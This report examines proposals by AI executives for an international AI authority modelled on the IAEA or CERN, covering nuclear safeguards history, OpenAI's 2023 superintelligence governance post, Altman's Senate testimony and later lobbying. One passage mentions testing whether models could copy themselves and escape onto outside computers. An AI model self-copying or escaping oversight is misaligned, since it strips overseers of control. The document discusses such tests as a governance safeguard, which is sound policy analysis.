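# AI executives' calls for an IAEA or CERN for artificial intelligence

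## What the IAEA and CERN do

Heads of AI companies have proposed modelling a world body for artificial intelligence on two organisations, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and CERN. The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear programmes to detect any diversion to weapons. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was founded in 1954. Its member states do research together and share the cost of machines too large for any one of them to build alone. Since 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has called for something like the IAEA. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has called for something like CERN, with an inspection body alongside it.

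Several terms recur in these proposals. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans and, in OpenAI's 2023 proposal, also far more capable than AGI. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Verification is any means by which outsiders can check that a party is keeping an agreement. The IAEA's verification system, called safeguards, consists of declarations, material accounting and inspections.

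### How the IAEA inspects

The IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, put promoting peaceful nuclear energy first. Seventy states signed it on 26 October 1956, after a conference of eighty-two (Bechhoefer and Stein, *Atoms for Peace*, 1957). The drafters planned for members to give the Agency uranium and plutonium, which it would pass to other members for peaceful projects and track through inspections. Article XII gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", but only for projects that the Agency assists or where states have asked for safeguards, so a state can be a full member without ever admitting an inspector.

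The duty to admit inspectors comes from another treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. Under it, five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons and promise to negotiate disarmament. Every other party gives up nuclear weapons, gains a right to civilian nuclear technology, and must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. As of 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 191 states with some form of safeguards agreement.

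The work starts when the state declares its nuclear material and sends the Agency the design of each facility, including the layout, the quantities of material, and the points where operators will measure them. According to the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary, a state once did not have to supply the design of a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material went in, when the plant could be almost complete. Since 1992, the standard has been for states to report a new facility as soon as they decide to build it.

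Material accounting comes next, and it resembles stocktaking in a warehouse. The operator measures what enters and leaves each part of a plant and from time to time takes a physical inventory. The gap between the books and the inventory is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock as measured

Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero when the material is in countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. It almost never is for liquids or powders, because every measurement has some error. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, and bookkeeping alone could not show that someone had removed that much. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, take samples for laboratory analysis, and compare the operator's records with the state's reports. In 2024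 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 such verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

The IAEA's yardstick is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235. The 80 kg in the example above would be ten significant quantities. How often inspectors come depends on how fast a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA's estimates range from 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form to 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium.

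Analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, dispute these figures. In a paper on the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's website, they argued that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be cut by a factor of about eight. If they are right, a state could divert enough plutonium for a bomb, about 1 kg, and stay well below the amount that inspectors aim to detect. The IAEA has kept its figures. The 25 kg figure for uranium was already in its first safeguards glossary, from 1980, which Moore (2025) discusses in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*.

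A graver weakness came to light in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had a comprehensive agreement and had admitted inspectors to its declared sites while running a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Inspectors could check whether declarations were correct but had few means of finding out whether they were complete. In May 1997 the Board of Governors, the IAEA's executive body, approved a model for an Additional Protocol, which requires a state to report much more, including uranium mines, and to give inspectors access to more places. States choose whether to accept it. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and the Protocol at the end of 2024, and 47 had only the agreement. Even with the Protocol, it takes time to reach a conclusion about a state.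 In its safeguards statement for 2024, reproduced by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137 states.

When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-state Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. The Agency's own penalties are mild. It can cut off its assistance, ask for the return of materials it supplied, and suspend the state's membership privileges. The Security Council decides whether to impose sanctions or authorise force, and the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers each hold a veto there.

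### What the IAEA cannot do

National regulators license nuclear plants. The IAEA has no power to forbid a plant or block its use, and its inspectors cannot shut down a reactor. Its safety standards bind only its own operations and those it assists, unless a state asks it to apply them more widely. Article XII of its Statute lets the Agency approve a reactor's design, but only where it supports the project or the parties have requested safeguards.

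IAEA inspections fall mainly on states that have renounced nuclear weapons, and the five recognised weapon states are largely exempt. Under what the IAEA calls a voluntary offer, each of the five lists some civilian facilities, and the Agency picks a few to inspect. The offers serve partly to reassure the nuclear industries of other countries, which feared that inspections would put them at a commercial disadvantage. In 2024 the Agency applied safeguards at ten selected facilities across the five states, according to figures that JAEA reproduces. ExportControls.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* notes that India, Israel and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons, never joined the treaty. They accept inspections only of particular items.

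A state can also leave the NPT, which permits withdrawal on three months' notice. North Korea joined in 1985, and in 1992 IAEA samples showed that its plutonium declaration could not be right. The IAEA's Board reported the case to the Security Council the next year. After a decade of bargaining, North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal in January 2003, and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The IAEA had detected the false declaration, but the international response failed to stop North Korea from building a bomb.

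Iran is still a party to the treaty, but it has not let inspectors into its bombed enrichment plants since Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Western governments were still demanding access at the Board's meeting of 19 November 2026. Iran holds 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, according to IAEA figures reported by the Associated Press (2026) in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. Under the Agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month.

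Pressure from the UN Security Council has not helped so far. In its *U.S. Statement* (2025), the U.S. government told the IAEA's Board in November 2025 that earlier Council resolutions on Iran were back in effect. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that eleven months later Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, urged Iran at the Council to grant access, which he called its legal obligation. Iran replies that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks. The reply has some force, because inspectors were due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the strikes began. The IAEA has no power to make a state admit inspectors or to protect a state that does.

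Despite these failures, nuclear weapons have spread less than many expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspections are part of the reason, though their effect is hard to separate from the effects of alliances, cost and lack of interest.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments had considered a much stronger body before they settled for the IAEA. In March 1946 a committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, concluded that inspection alone would not keep nations from building bombs. The committee reasoned that a country with its own uranium and plutonium plants could use the material for bombs if its policy changed, and that rival countries would have strong reasons to deceive inspectors. It proposed that an international authority own the mines and run the dangerous plants. Any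 national plant of that kind would then be a warning sign, whatever its declared purpose.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as delegate, presented a version of this proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the system of control was working.

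The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons before setting up controls. Under Baruch's sequence, it would have had to open its territory and give up its own programme while the Americans kept their monopoly for an unspecified time. It also refused to lose its veto, its one protection in a body where it expected to be outvoted. Washington found the Soviet order equally unacceptable because it meant disarming on a promise that nobody could check. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The IAEA, created later, inspects nuclear facilities but does not own them, an arrangement that Acheson and Lilienthal's committee had judged too weak.

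### How CERN works

CERN raises none of these problems because it controls nobody. After the Second World War, physicists such as Niels Bohr pressed European governments to jointly fund a laboratory that none could afford alone, according to an assessment of CERN as a model for AI by Chatham House, a London policy institute. Under Article II of its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), CERN builds and runs particle accelerators for "research of a pure scientific and fundamental character". It must publish its results or make them generally available, and it "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". However, no member has to share information if it thinks that doing so would harm its security.

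CERN's member states contribute according to national income. Their contributions for 2026 total 1,232 million Swiss francs, according to CERN's table, with Germany paying 20.4 per cent, Britain 15.1 and France 13.0. Each state has one vote in the governing Council, so Estonia, which pays 2 million francs, has as much say as Germany, which pays 252 million. CERN (2024) has compared its budget to that of a medium-sized European university. Outside agencies pay much of the cost of the experiments.

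CERN has 25 member states and 11 associates, according to its *Our Member States*, and a new member needs the consent of all the others. Israel is the only full member outside Europe, though scientists from over 600 institutes around the world use the facilities. The United States and Japan are observers, and China has a cooperation agreement. Yugoslavia left in 1961, and Spain left in 1969 but rejoined in 1983.

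The Convention does not let CERN inspect another laboratory, forbid an experiment or bind a state that has not joined. CERN had no say when the United States began a larger accelerator of its own in Texas in the late 1980s, which Congress cancelled in 1993 over its cost. CERN can withhold its own cooperation, as its Council did when it suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. It also depends on its members' willingness to pay. Its planned next large machine, the Future Circular Collider, would cost about 19 billion dollars, and the funding was not settled in May 2026 (Feresin, 2026, *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*).

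### Other models, and six questions to ask of any proposal

Executives have cited four more bodies or systems of rules. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published climate research for governments and makes no rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in the United States before they may fly and can ground aircraft it finds unsafe. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets international aviation standards, and its members either write them into national law or give notice that they will deviate from them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body funded by the US brokerage firms it oversees. It writes and enforces rules for those firms under the supervision of a federal agency.

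The IAEA and CERN differ so much that naming one as a model leaves most of a proposal's design open. "An IAEA for AI" might mean an inspectorate for every country or one that exempts the leading powers, as the IAEA does. Six questions help show how specific a proposal is: what it covers, who joins, what powers the body has, how it checks compliance, what happens to violators, and what the first steps and dates are. For the IAEA and CERN, the answers are in their founding texts and later agreements.

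| Question | IAEA | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Nuclear material in peaceful use | Basic research in particle physics |
| Who joins? | Any state that the members approve; inspection of all peaceful material is a duty only for states without recognised weapons | 25 states; new ones need unanimous consent |
| What powers? | To inspect and report, but not to license or forbid | To build and run its own machines |
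| How does it check compliance? | Declarations, accounts, seals, cameras, visits | Audited accounts of its own spending |
| What happens to violators? | Loss of aid and privileges; report to the Security Council | Loss of vote for large arrears; the Council can end membership |
| First steps and dates? | Preparatory commission from October 1956; in force July 1957 | Provisional council in 1952; in force September 1954 |

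Both sets of founders answered the sixth question precisely. An annex to the IAEA's Statute created a preparatory commission of eighteen states on the day of signing and gave it tasks including the first budget and a site for the headquarters. Eighteen states had to ratify the Statute, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, so that the Agency could not begin without some of the most important countries. The Statute (1956) came into force nine months after it opened for signature. CERN took longer. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* starts with a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie to a conference in Lausanne in 1949. A UNESCO resolution followed in 1950, then an agreement on a provisional council in February 1952 and the Convention in July 1953. Neither timetable covered the hardest part of an inspectorate's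 work, which is searching for undeclared activities. The Additional Protocol, which widened that search, came forty years after the IAEA opened.

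## OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an IAEA for superintelligence

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), posted on its website on 22 May, proposed an international authority to oversee work on superintelligence. Sam Altman signed it with Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The post has fewer than a thousand words and covers the authority in one paragraph. When it was published, ChatGPT was six months old, and Altman had raised the same idea in the US Senate six days earlier.

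### Altman's Senate testimony

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May dealt mainly with American rules. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted models to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape onto outside computers, and independent experts to audit the results.

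Another witness, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, was the first to bring up an international body. He said in his opening statement that the world might need something like CERN, neutral and devoted to AI safety instead of physics. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that Senator Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, mistakenly took CERN to be an "international arbiter of nuclear research". Durbin asked how a world body could regulate fairly when so much of the activity lay outside American jurisdiction. Marcus said that this was above his pay grade, and Altman asked to speak.

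Altman said that the United States should lead and act first, but that effective rules had to be global, and he cited the IAEA as a precedent. He admitted that the idea sounded naive but argued that it could work because of the supply chain for advanced chips, the small number of competitive chips, and the power of the United States over the companies involved. He said these factors could allow the United States to set standards that other countries would need to go along with.

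States admit IAEA inspectors under treaties they have signed, whereas Altman was describing leverage over supply, which needs no treaty and might need no organisation. Later in the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham said that no world body would get this right without doing something about China. Altman replied that it did not necessarily have to be "a world organization", so long as some set of controls had global effect. In later years he developed this idea into proposals for a US-led body.

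Senator Jon Ossoff also asked Altman to define which models the rules would cover, and Altman offered two definitions, as Hendrix records. A compute threshold would be the easiest to write, but it would have to change as developers found more efficient algorithms. For example, if better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could match a model at the original threshold with one eighth of the computation. Altman preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, which he thought harder but more accurate. Pressed for examples, he named a model that could help create novel biological agents and one that could change people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion or manipulation.

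Altman's persuasion example seems inconsistent with his statement to Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for systems on the way to AGI, not for what models could do at the time. He had already told Senator Josh Hawley that existing models' ability to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. Marcus had cited early research in which opinionated language models shifted their users' views. Read literally, Altman's persuasion threshold might have covered GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. He was answering off the cuff, and had asked to send a considered reply instead, but the exchange shows that the models covered by a capability threshold depend heavily on its wording and on who writes it.

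Altman was more cautious in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023). He asked the government to consider licensing or registration above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". He also asked policymakers to consider how to apply licensing globally, and to examine "potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms".

### Coordination among developers

OpenAI began its post of 22 May by calling it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. It expected superintelligence to be more powerful than any earlier technology, and argued that because the technology might threaten human existence, governments and companies could not wait for harm before acting. It compared superintelligence to nuclear energy and synthetic biology. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on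 how to control a superintelligence* pointed out at the time that the company had defined the term only loosely.

OpenAI's first proposal was coordination among the leading developers. One of its two examples was a joint project, set up by major governments, that "many current efforts become part of". This goes well beyond CERN, which never absorbed a rival laboratory. It is closer to the authority that Acheson and Lilienthal's committee proposed in 1946, which would have run dangerous nuclear plants itself. Such a project would presumably take over chips, staff and unreleased models from companies whose value depends on them, including OpenAI. OpenAI did not discuss who would own the results, who would pay, or whether a company could refuse to join.

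The other example is an agreement, backed by the new authority's power, to limit the growth of AI capability at the frontier to a certain rate per year. The IAEA does nothing similar, since its inspectors check where nuclear material is and do not limit progress in nuclear engineering. A limit on growth needs a unit of measurement, such as the kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA uses, and OpenAI did not name one. Developers also learn what a model can do only during and after training, so a regulator that wanted to prevent a breach would have to predict capability from something measurable beforehand, most obviously compute. It would then face the problem of the moving threshold that Altman had described to Ossoff.

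OpenAI added that individual companies should meet "an extremely high standard of acting responsibly". It did not describe the standard.

### The authority and its powers

On the authority itself the text is more definite. OpenAI wrote that the world was "likely to eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would be subject to an international authority. That authority could:

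- inspect systems
- require audits
- test whether systems comply with safety standards
- restrict how far a developer deploys a system
- restrict the level of security under which a developer keeps it

The list ends in "etc.", so OpenAI did not mean it to be complete. It does not include a power to stop a training run, though the annual limit on capability growth would seem to require one.

The IAEA has the first two powers, within the limits of each state's agreement. But it cannot order tighter security at a plant that a state builds and runs without its help, or restrict the plant's operation. A body that could limit how widely a company releases a product would therefore be a licensing authority, closer to the FAA, the American aviation regulator, than to the IAEA, which OpenAI named as its model, though the FAA has the backing of a national government.

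The proposed authority would also cover the leading powers, which the IAEA largely exempts. It would apply to any effort above the threshold, and so first to the countries and companies furthest ahead, which in 2023 meant above all the United States and OpenAI. The US government would have had to let an international body restrict its leading firms. No nuclear power has accepted anything comparable from the IAEA, and the Baruch Plan, which would have required it, failed.

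OpenAI thought the authority could monitor AI development by tracking compute and energy use, which "could go a long way" and gave some hope that the idea could be put into practice. Large training runs need many chips and a great deal of electricity, physical inputs that an outsider might measure, somewhat as nuclear inspectors count fuel assemblies. Whether compute can be tracked well enough is contested.

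OpenAI said the authority should deal only with existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. Individual countries would decide matters such as what an AI may say. This is one of the proposal's more practical points, because governments that disagree about free speech could still agree to inspect for dangerous capabilities, just as the Soviet Union and the United States both joined the IAEA.

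OpenAI's last main idea is that people need the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe, which it called an open research question. The authority is supposed to test systems for compliance with safety standards, and those standards depend on this research. A nuclear inspector can check whether 8 kg of plutonium is missing because physicists know roughly how much a bomb needs. Nobody in 2023 could have written an equivalent standard for a superintelligence. The authority could have required audits and good security from its first day, but its tests would have had to wait for the research.

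### The exemption, and the argument against stopping

OpenAI wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without this kind of regulation, including "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". It considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies, and thought society would probably handle them appropriately. It argued that applying the same standards to weaker systems would draw attention away from the dangerous ones. Altman had posted the week before that regulation should take effect above a capability threshold, according to the newsletter *What Did OpenAI Do This Week?* (2023).

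OpenAI called for strong public oversight of AI systems above the proposed capability threshold. It said that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems. The company said it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this but planned to experiment.

OpenAI gave two reasons for building superintelligence despite the danger. It expected the technology to bring enormous economic and social gains, and it believed that trying to stop its development would be risky and difficult. OpenAI argued that the benefits are so large that people will keep trying to build it. The company added that the cost falls each year, the number of developers is growing fast, and superintelligence lies on the path the technology is already following. Stopping it would, in OpenAI's view, take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might fail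 anyway.

The argument has force, but it also counts against OpenAI's proposal. An authority that covers every effort above a threshold has to find undeclared ones. A developer trying to avoid a capability cap would have as much reason to hide its work as Iraq had before 1991, so if enforcing a ban requires global surveillance, enforcing a cap may require a good deal of it too.

OpenAI could answer that developers who can work legally under inspection have less reason to work in secret than developers facing a ban, and that the authority need monitor only the few projects large enough to matter. But OpenAI also cited the falling cost of development. As that cost falls, more groups can afford dangerous work, and the authority must either monitor more and smaller projects or leave some unmonitored. OpenAI's position therefore holds up best if the dangerous projects stay few and large, at least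 until people learn how to make them safe.

### How specific the proposal was

The six questions show where OpenAI had worked out its proposal and where it had not.

| Question | What OpenAI specified | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Efforts above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute | The value of the threshold and who sets it |
| Who joins? | An "international" authority | Which states, and whether it could start without China or the United States |
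| What powers? | Inspection, audits, safety tests, limits on deployment, security requirements | Power over training itself; appeals |
| How does it check compliance? | Inspection, with tracking of compute and energy | How to find undeclared efforts |
| What happens to violators? | Nothing | Penalties, and who imposes them |
| First steps and dates? | Companies begin voluntarily, then individual countries | All dates, and the step from national rules to a world body |

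OpenAI suggested that companies could first voluntarily agree to start on "elements of what such an agency might one day require", and that individual countries could then follow. Neither step needs a treaty, so both could begin immediately, and the companies would gain experience that later rules could draw on. Unlike the IAEA's founders, however, OpenAI gave no government a task, and it proposed no conference or negotiation.

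The gap on sanctions is at least as serious. An AI authority that referred its hard cases to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA does, could do little about a breach in the United States or China, because both hold a veto there. OpenAI might have intended another sanction, such as withholding chips, which would fit what Altman told the senators, but it did not say so.

### Altman's tour and written answers

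Altman spent part of that spring and summer travelling to meet governments and students. *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023) reports that he and others signed a statement on 30 May, while he was abroad, ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A week later in Abu Dhabi, he presented the IAEA as a case in which the world had recognised a very dangerous technology and agreed on guard rails, according to the Associated Press report in Euronews' *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (2023). He called his message nuanced, since AI was "not that dangerous today but it can get dangerous fast", a view that explains both the exemption for current models and the call for a world inspectorate.

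*Sam Altman* (Warner, 2023) reported that Altman also told his hosts he hoped the region could play "a central role in a global conversation" about safe AI. The United Arab Emirates is an autocracy, and the Associated Press noted that rights groups accuse it of using spyware against activists and journalists. Andrew Jackson, who headed a company belonging to G42, an Emirati group with ties to the country's national security adviser, spoke before Altman. Euronews reported that Jackson called the Emirati AI sector "a political powerhouse" that would be "central to AI regulation globally".

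Three weeks earlier, in his written testimony, Altman had called it essential to develop AI "with democratic values in mind". The two positions are compatible if the Emirates were only to be inspected, since the IAEA has many autocracies among its members and inspection is most useful in countries that others do not trust. They are harder to reconcile if the Emirates helped write the rules. OpenAI's post does not discuss membership.

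On 22 June Altman answered the senators' follow-up questions in writing. His *Questions for the Record* (2023) supported registration, disclosure and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". He compared this with licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Licence holders might have to assess risks before release and adopt the best available security. But he said there were "many open questions", including how to define these models and how to avoid burdening smaller firms.

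Kennedy had also asked for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release, but Altman described OpenAI's internal practice instead. A safety board reviewed models that were likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. The company sometimes set numerical targets, such as the share of harmful requests that a model must refuse, and at other times judged whether its understanding of the risks had settled enough. A company can review its own models this way, but an inspectorate would find it difficult because a developer that fails a test will want to know the pass mark.

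When Altman testified to lawmakers again in May 2025, he asked for regulation that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) described his testimony as "worlds away" from that of 2023.

### The United Nations responds

The most prominent supporter of the idea was António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. On 12 June 2023, at a press conference about online disinformation, he said that he "would be favourable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023), a Reuters report carried by MalaysiaNow, connected his remarks with the AI executives' proposal. *There are growing calls for a global AI watchdog*, from the Australian broadcaster SBS, also called his remarks an endorsement.

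The UN's transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, shows that Guterres's actual words were more guarded, and that he had in mind a much weaker agency than one with power to restrict deployment. He said that only member states, not the UN Secretariat, could create such an agency. He liked the IAEA's solid base of knowledge and the fact that it had "some regulatory functions", which he acknowledged were limited. He also thought it practically impossible to set a permanent regulatory framework for such a fast-moving field, and in many areas he preferred codes of conduct and other soft rules that could change with it.

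Guterres had some doubts about the executives too. OpenAI's chief executive had recently met the UN's senior managers, and Guterres found it interesting that the people developing AI were the first to ask for regulation. But he said it was "not clear what exactly some of them mean". He announced that he would appoint an advisory body, which he had the power to create himself, to prepare initiatives. He launched it in October 2023 with remarks published as *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*.

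### Regulatory capture and present harms

American free-market critics suspected OpenAI of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Econlib, an economics website, argued that licences would let OpenAI keep competitors out "by government fiat" instead of staying ahead of them through costly innovation. As in other industries, audits and licence applications cost roughly the same for a large firm as for a small one, so they hurt the small firm more.

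The Washington Examiner's *Four reasons why the OpenAI CEO would lobby for more regulation* argues partly from history. Monsanto lobbied for rules on genetically modified food, Mattel for rules on toys, and the big meat packers for federal inspection of meat. It adds that regulation lets a company tell local critics that its product must be safe because the government oversees it. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman, the Creator of ChatGPT, Asks Congress to Please Regulate AI* noted that new rules would bind Altman and, perhaps more importantly, his competitors. At the hearing, Marcus had mentioned another commercial interest in support of global rules, saying that without them companies might have to train a separate model for each of some 190 countries.

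OpenAI's defence is that it asked for small developers to be left alone. Altman urged the senators not to hold back start-ups, researchers and open-source projects, and the post exempts everything below the threshold. A firm that wanted to use licences as a barrier in 2023 would have asked for them on models like those its competitors were then building. This is a good answer for start-ups but a weaker one for a company about to catch up with OpenAI. Such a company would reach the threshold just as it became a serious rival, and would then face costs that OpenAI could more easily bear. A commercial motive does not show that a rule is bad, however, since meat inspection helped the big packers and also made meat safer.

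Other critics thought the proposal would bind OpenAI too little. The journalist Kevin Drum, on his blog Jabberwocking, estimated that AGI was ten or fifteen years away and superintelligence nearly twenty. On that timetable, Altman was offering to regulate something far off while opposing licences and audits for the systems OpenAI was already selling. Drum called it "pie in the sky". His timetable now looks too slow, but the objection does not depend on it. A company that proposes a threshold above every existing model gives up nothing for the time being. Drum's complaint and the charge of regulatory capture can both be right, because the rules might place no limits on OpenAI at first and shut out its rivals later.

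A related worry was that talk of superintelligence would draw attention away from harm that AI and other digital technology were already doing. Guterres said at the same press conference that possible future catastrophes "should not distract us" from violence, human rights abuses and the loss of privacy. At the Senate hearing, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed a new agency partly because she did not want to slow work on "real risks right now", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. She preferred rules for particular uses of AI, enforced by existing regulators. Senators at the hearing also asked about faked election information, copyright, local news and jobs, none of which OpenAI's proposed authority would have dealt with.

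OpenAI had written that "we must mitigate the risks of today's AI technology too", and the narrow remit it proposed for the authority left national governments free to do so. But a legislature that spends its time on one problem has less for another. Guterres wanted work on both to proceed together, which is probably right if governments have the capacity. He doubted that they did, saying that states and international organisations struggled to compete with the technology companies in scientific and technical knowledge.

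OpenAI called the proposal "our initial thinking", which partly answers complaints that it was vague. That is a fair reason for not giving a compute figure for the threshold, since any figure published in May 2023 would soon have needed revision, and for omitting details of membership and penalties, which governments might reasonably expect to negotiate. It is a weaker excuse for not explaining how national rules would become international ones. Companies and individual countries could carry out both of OpenAI's suggested steps in full without creating an IAEA for superintelligence.

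## OpenAI's lobbying on national rules since 2023

In its 2023 post, OpenAI described national rules as a step towards an international authority, so its later lobbying of legislatures and governments is some evidence of how seriously it meant the proposal. The post exempted weaker systems, so OpenAI could oppose rules on those without contradicting itself, but opposition to rules on the most capable models is harder to explain.

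### The EU's AI Act

The charge of inconsistency dates from June 2023, four weeks after the post. While Altman was touring capitals and calling for global regulation, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported that the company had tried to weaken the draft AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The Act requires transparency and human oversight, among other things, for AI systems it classes as "high risk". Perrigo had obtained European Commission records of its dealings with OpenAI, including a seven-page white paper from September 2022.

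In the white paper, OpenAI asked for four changes. The most important concerned general-purpose systems, such as its language model GPT-3. A draft by EU governments exempted a company from the duties for high-risk systems if its instructions ruled out high-risk uses, but withdrew the exemption from any company with "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. OpenAI objected that this would encourage companies to avoid looking for misuse. It wanted to keep the exemption for companies that ruled out high-risk uses, regularly assessed possible misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The objection was sound, but OpenAI did not suggest who should decide whether a company's steps were reasonable.

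OpenAI also asked the EU to drop an amendment that would have classed as high risk any system whose text could pass for a human's, and to rely on a duty to disclose AI-generated content instead. It wanted to make safety updates without a new conformity assessment each time, provided it withdrew any update that later proved harmful. It also wanted the rules on education and hiring to cover only decisions about people, so that a model would not count as high risk for drafting exam questions or job advertisements that a person would then edit.

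Much of this lobbying succeeded. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment on human-like text and put powerful general-purpose models in a separate category with fewer duties. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter rules, so OpenAI's influence is hard to measure. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

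The white paper is weak evidence of inconsistency. OpenAI wrote it eight months before proposing an international authority, and it dealt with GPT-3, a model trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations. No plausible threshold for superintelligence would have covered it. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, made a better point to Perrigo: OpenAI boasted of its safety practices but resisted when lawmakers wanted to make them a legal minimum. Even that is a little unfair, since OpenAI had proposed making some of those practices a condition of the exemption.

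In May 2023, while he was promoting global rules for AI, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. He later said that it had no plans to leave. The remark was awkward, but it illustrates one of the better arguments for global rules, which is that a company can threaten to leave one jurisdiction but not the whole world.

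OpenAI has since accepted more of the European regime. Its *EU Economic Blueprint* (2026) notes that the company was the first US developer to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. The blueprint also urges the EU to continue with "regulatory simplification".

### California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 is the hard case, because it covered only very large training runs. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill applied to a model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, about 300 times as many as GPT-3 took, and that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also applied to versions of such a model that someone had fine-tuned (trained further) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10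 million. From 2027 a state agency could reset the compute figures, which dealt with the problem of the moving threshold that Altman had described to Senator Ossoff.

The cost condition protected small developers, because a start-up that could not spend $100 million on one model would stay below the bill's main threshold however cheap computing became. If 10¹⁸ operations cost one dollar, for example, a run of 10²⁶ costs exactly $100 million. If the price then halves, a developer can use almost twice as much computation before the bill applies. The condition also meant that the bill would have missed a dangerous model trained cheaply.

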